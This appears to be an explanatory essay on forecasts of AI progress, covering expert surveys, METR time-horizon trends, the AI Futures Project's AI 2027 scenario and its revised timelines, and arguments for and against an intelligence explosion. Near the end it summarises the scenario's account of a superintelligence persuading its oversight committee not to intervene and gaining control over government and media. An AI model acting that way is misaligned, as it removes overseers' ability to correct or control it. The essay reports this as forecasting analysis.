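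The 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in less than three years. The survey specified "without more input from humans", and OpenAI's researchers passed ideas between groups of agents, so the result might not count under a strict reading. Even so, the forecast was far too late, and it was three years later than the same survey's date for machines that can do every task.

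LEAP's experts were more divided on a looser version of the question, which also counted substantial help from AI. In August and September 2025, about a year before the question was answered, the top quarter put the chance by 2040 at 81% and the bottom quarter at 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

LEAP's 2026 forecasts have also started to look slow. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they would take a human expert. When the spring survey opened on 20 April, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already covered 84% of the increase the median expert had expected by the end of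 the year.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey did better. Their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. But those who expected human-level AI soon and those who expected it much later were about equally accurate, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Accuracy over one year is therefore little help in choosing between forecasts that are decades apart, and forecasters such as the AI Futures Project use explicit models of AI progress instead.

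Good's forecast was too early, while recent experts have mostly predicted that AI would gain abilities later than it did. The recent forecasts that can already be checked are mainly about mathematics, software and text, where AI has improved fastest. Their errors are a weak reason to move all the experts' dates earlier, because "every task" also includes work such as surgery and house wiring.

### Research as the last thing to go

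The 2023 survey had no question about a general data-analysing system, but several of its 39 tasks come close. One was to answer factual questions better than an expert by finding the answers online, which is retrieval, while others required something more like insight. Respondents expected six of the tasks to take longer than ten years, and five of those were forms of research.

| Task | Expected wait from 2023 |
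|---|---|
| Explore a virtual world and write down the equations that govern it | 12 years |
| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 12 years |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 years |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a top conference | 19 years |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 years |
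| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 27 years |

The predicted order has not been very accurate. AI seems to have done the task at the bottom of the table first, probably because a computer can check a proof. AI has also proved many theorems that top journals would want to publish, though it is less clear that it can think of good theorems to prove. By the table's order, writing a sound research paper should have been easier, but none of the 135 papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown* in 2026 met every requirement.

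The virtual-world task is closest to what people hope a machine could do by reading vast amounts of data, because it requires finding a law that nobody has supplied. The closest test so far is perhaps Eulig's physics simulation, in which agents often got the right result but explained it wrongly. Grace and colleagues also asked about explanations, and only 20% of respondents gave better than even odds that people using a typical leading AI system in 2028 would be able to learn its true reasons for a choice.

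## The AI Futures Project's forecasts of superintelligence

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts several times, first to later dates and then to earlier ones. In its update of 10 November 2026, the group predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

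Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He was already known for a 2021 blog post that predicted the next five years of AI and turned out to be largely right. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median forecast when the scenario was published was 2028, a year later than the date in its title, and his colleagues' medians were later still.

In its scenario, the AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that is "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes this definition, which is close to Bostrom's. In November 2027 of the scenario, 400,000 copies of an AI called Agent-5 work together. The gap in ability between Agent-5 and the best human AI researcher is twice the gap between that researcher and a typical scientist at a leading company. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone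 in 2030.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original forecasting method in December 2025. It uses these milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | do all AI research, making every human researcher at the company obsolete |
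| Superintelligent AI researcher | beat the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | at least match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | beat the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Suppose the median professional scores 100 on a test and the best person scores 150. The gap is 50, so a superintelligence would have to score 150 + 2 × 50, or 250.

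The first three milestones cover only AI research. A superhuman AI researcher might be ordinary at medicine or negotiation, so it would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense. It still matters because, by Good's argument, it could start an intelligence explosion. The group calls its method of getting from skill at AI research to general ability "very rough", so its dates for superintelligence are less reliable than its dates for automated coders.

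The model has three stages. In the first, it extends a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete until AI can do all of a company's coding. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. Kosmos was weak at this kind of judgement. In the third, AI does all the research, and the model estimates how quickly AI improves itself.

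### METR's time horizons

The coding trend uses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time human experts take to do it, and the AI is often several times faster.

METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do most of the tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

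*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

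Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an earlier update, calculates that horizons grow about 3.3 times a year if they double every seven months, and about 10 times if they double every 3.5 months.

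The measurements are very noisy for the best models. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. Unlike most work, the tasks are self-contained and a computer can usually mark them. METR compares its human times with those of a new employee who doesn't yet know the project, so someone familiar with it would often be faster.

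### How the doubling time changes the date

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, and an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,560 hours, or a little over a year of full-time work. That is 64 times as long, so the horizon must double six times. If an automated coder instead needs a horizon of 163,840 hours, or about 78 years of full-time work, the horizon must double twelve times.

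| Doubling time | Date for 2,560 hours | Date for 163,840 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 7 months | May 2030 | November 2033 |
| Fixed at 3.6 months | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| 3.6 months at first, each doubling 20% shorter than the last | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| 3.6 months at first, each doubling 20% longer than the last | November 2029 | October 2038 |

In the third row, the six doublings take 3.6, 2.9, 2.3, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2 months, or about 13 months in total. The total never exceeds 18 months however many doublings we add, so the required horizon has little effect on it. The required horizon matters a great deal if each doubling takes longer than the last.

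Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo has asked whether a horizon of one month at an 80% success rate would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. In December 2025 he tried different horizon trends in the group's model while keeping his other assumptions. When he used a fixed doubling time, instead of having each doubling take less time than the last, the forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he set the fixed doubling time to about four months, in line with the faster recent pace, the forecast was 2030.

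The group argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite, which requires the doublings to get shorter. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the shortening begins. METR found that a fixed doubling time fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suspected that the recent speed-up came from a large increase in one type of training, which companies could not keep expanding at the same rate. He expected a slowdown within a year or two, but the latest doubling time shows no sign of one.

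### Effective compute

The group's model treats progress as a result of growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* estimates three yearly growth factors. Better hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms get 3 times as much out of the same computing:

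1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold a year, which would mean a thousandfold increase in three years and a ten-billionfold increase in ten years. Some estimates are higher, particularly for algorithms.

Spending is the factor least likely to keep growing at this rate. If it started at $100 billion a year and grew 2.5-fold annually, it would reach about $950 trillion a year after ten years, several times the output of the world economy. If spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year.

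The effect of the extra compute on ability is less clear. If each step up in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold yearly growth raises ability steadily, by one step a year. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold each year.

AI can add to this growth by helping researchers find better algorithms. Suppose it doubles the speed of algorithm research. One year then brings two years' worth of algorithmic gains, a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, and effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 9, or about 34.

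### What could start or stop an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up research further. A commenter on the blog Interconnects, defending *AI 2027*, suggests that people working without AI might need about five years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. If the superhuman coders made research five times as fast, the same step would take one year.

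Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because experiments also take time to run. Suppose a researcher needs two weeks to program an experiment and two weeks to run it on the company's chips. If AI does the programming ten times as fast, the job takes about 15 days instead of 28. Even instant programming would only halve the time. To go faster, the company needs more chips, or better research taste so that it can learn as much from fewer experiments.

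Diminishing returns are another obstacle, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Suppose each improvement takes 1.5 times as much research as the last but lets AI do twice as much research per month. Each improvement then takes 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75%, of the time of the one before, and progress accelerates. If each improvement instead takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, it takes 125% of the time, and progress slows down.

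*AI 2027* assumed that each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take about 70% as long as the last. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if better research taste is the only source of improvement. Doubling times shrink in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shrink at least as quickly as *AI 2027* assumed. More chips can still speed up progress in the other simulations, so superintelligence remains possible in those too. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would within three.

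AI research is unusual because most of its experiments run on computers. Fields such as medicine need real-world tests, which could delay superintelligence in the full sense even if they barely delayed a superhuman AI researcher. A very capable AI might design better trials or need fewer of them, but it is hard to say how much time that would save.

### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

The table shows how the group's median forecasts have changed. The "superhuman coder" in the first row is a more demanding version of the automated coder.

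| Published | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland: 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Brendan Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | all authors: probably 2027 |

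The original method, described in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. In May 2025, after criticism of the model, Lifland moved his forecast slightly later.

The December 2025 revision was much larger. With Lifland's median assumptions, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. About two years of the difference came from expecting less help from AI before it could do all the coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. Three other changes added about a year each: slower growth in computing and staff, the need for computing to run experiments, and new estimates of the time-horizon trend. The group says changes to the model mattered more than new evidence, so most of this delay came from correcting earlier mistakes.

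The new model's representative date for superintelligence was July 2034, according to 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese summary.

The dates then began to move earlier. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder more than a year earlier, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. METR had meanwhile estimated that Opus 4.6's time horizon was twice as long as the previous leading model's.

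By August the group wanted a method that did not depend on guessing the required horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of an automated coder in May 2028.

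The starting uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. METR found only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With a starting uplift of 1.2 and the same doubling time, the date would be May 2029. Two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave dates similar to Kokotajlo's. In the same update, the group estimated that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

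### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR published an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though any figure from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the rate of improvement on Anthropic's own index of test scores was 1.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

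Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest, the chance of that happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They point out that speeding up all progress by 1.7 is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Based on DeepMind's growth factors, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 times as fast as usual to produce that speedup, if hardware and spending grow as before and progress follows the number of tenfold increases in effective compute.

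Lifland and colleagues then made several new forecasts. They extended the recent trend in research taste and got a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Using Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it had automated, they got late 2027, and using employees' estimates of their productivity, they got mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. They also estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

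The February date is the least convincing. If fewer than 4% of simulations match what happened, the model may be wrong in ways that keeping only those simulations doesn't fix. The productivity estimates are also doubtful. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

Much also depends on METR's judgement. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the acceleration, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the true acceleration were 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. However, METR saw no sign of a major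 bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the redacted details could help other companies go faster.

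A small experiment supports the idea that better models speed up research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment was a pilot with one well-defined task, so it provides little evidence about choosing what to research.

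Other forecasters have also moved their dates. The forecasting group Sentinel now expects superhuman AI in about 2028 instead of 2031, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The blogger also asks why one report changed so many minds when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their fast internal progress for months. If several forecasters moved because of the same report, their agreement adds little evidence.

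### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, a strong claim that needs strong evidence. *From AGI to ASI* accepts that this is a strong assumption and adds that accelerating growth in nature usually meets limits and levels off in an S-shaped curve.

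Thorstad's best-supported objection is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of components on a computer chip doubled regularly for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that one slow step can hold back a whole process, and that computers face physical limits such as energy supply. He points out that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting.

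The chip example can also support the case for an intelligence explosion. Chips kept improving because companies hired enough researchers to make up for the growing difficulty, and a company can copy an AI researcher far more quickly than it can train a person. An explosion depends on the supply of research growing faster than the difficulty. The group's newer model includes both diminishing returns and limited computing for experiments, and still produces an explosion in some simulations.

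Modest gains can also be enough to reach superintelligence. Computers improved steadily at chess, without any explosion, until they beat every human. An intelligence explosion could produce a superintelligence before levelling off, since even the group's definition requires only a finite lead over people. *From AGI to ASI* says nobody knows where the limits on automated AI research lie.

Thorstad's argument is therefore much stronger against indefinite growth than against a few years of very fast progress. A year of acceleration at Anthropic is evidence for the latter, but an S-shaped curve would also begin with a short period of acceleration.

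The technologist Ramez Naam tried to measure the feedback instead. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published before METR's report on Anthropic, he estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expected very rapid progress, and warned that he might be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have.

### Can AI do the messy part of research?

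In a later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects more directly to the dates by comparing METR's trend with OpenAI's records of its own research. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

OpenAI's October success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours at most, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. That is a roughly 13-fold gap, or nearly four doublings. If the ratio stayed the same, AI performance on real work would lag behind performance on METR's tests by a little over a year. Naam thinks the ratio is growing, which would make the delay longer. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

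Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Faisal reports the same split in METR's November results, in which no model reached the human standard on work that depended heavily on judgement.

A superhuman AI researcher would need research taste, which is mostly open-ended, so if the gap persists, AI could do all of a company's coding and still need people to decide what to build. Lifland and colleagues expect AI's research taste to improve quickly too, but they have less data on it than on coding. A good test would be to give AI and human researchers the same computing budget, let them choose their own experiments, and compare the results a year later.

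### Capability, effects and definitions

Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will produce superintelligence. They expect the pace of social change to depend more on people and organisations than on improvements in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI could be transformative and still "normal", like electricity and the internet.

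According to *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026), Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask how people could redesign the trials. Suppose a company built a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and patients got no new drugs from it until 2035. The AI Futures Project would have forecast the capability correctly, but its effects would have arrived slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues expected.

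Kapoor and colleagues disagree with *AI 2027* about what would happen after superintelligence arrived. They reject the view that it would simply sweep institutions aside. In *AI 2027*, a superintelligence persuades the committee overseeing it not to intervene, and later gets permission to expand because of the money involved and its control over government and media. Whether institutions can slow a superintelligence down therefore depends partly on how good it is at persuasion and politics, capabilities that forecasts of AI research speed don't cover.

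Some forecast dates differ only because the forecasters define their terms differently. Thezvi uses "superintelligence" for an AI that can automate all AI research, while the AI Futures Project reserves the word for a system far better than the best people at virtually everything. Reports of Sentinel's forecast use the term "superhuman AI", which could mean either. Meeting DeepMind's standard, which compares a machine with tens of thousands of experts, might require many copies of the AI Futures Project's superintelligence working together.

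Forecasts also differ for reasons other than their definitions. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050, if it came this century, under a definition that was easier to meet than the project's top-expert-dominating AI. Six months later, Lifland and colleagues gave the harder milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's report, published between the two forecasts, may explain part of the gap, but a gap of more than twenty years mainly reflects disagreement about how quickly AI will improve.
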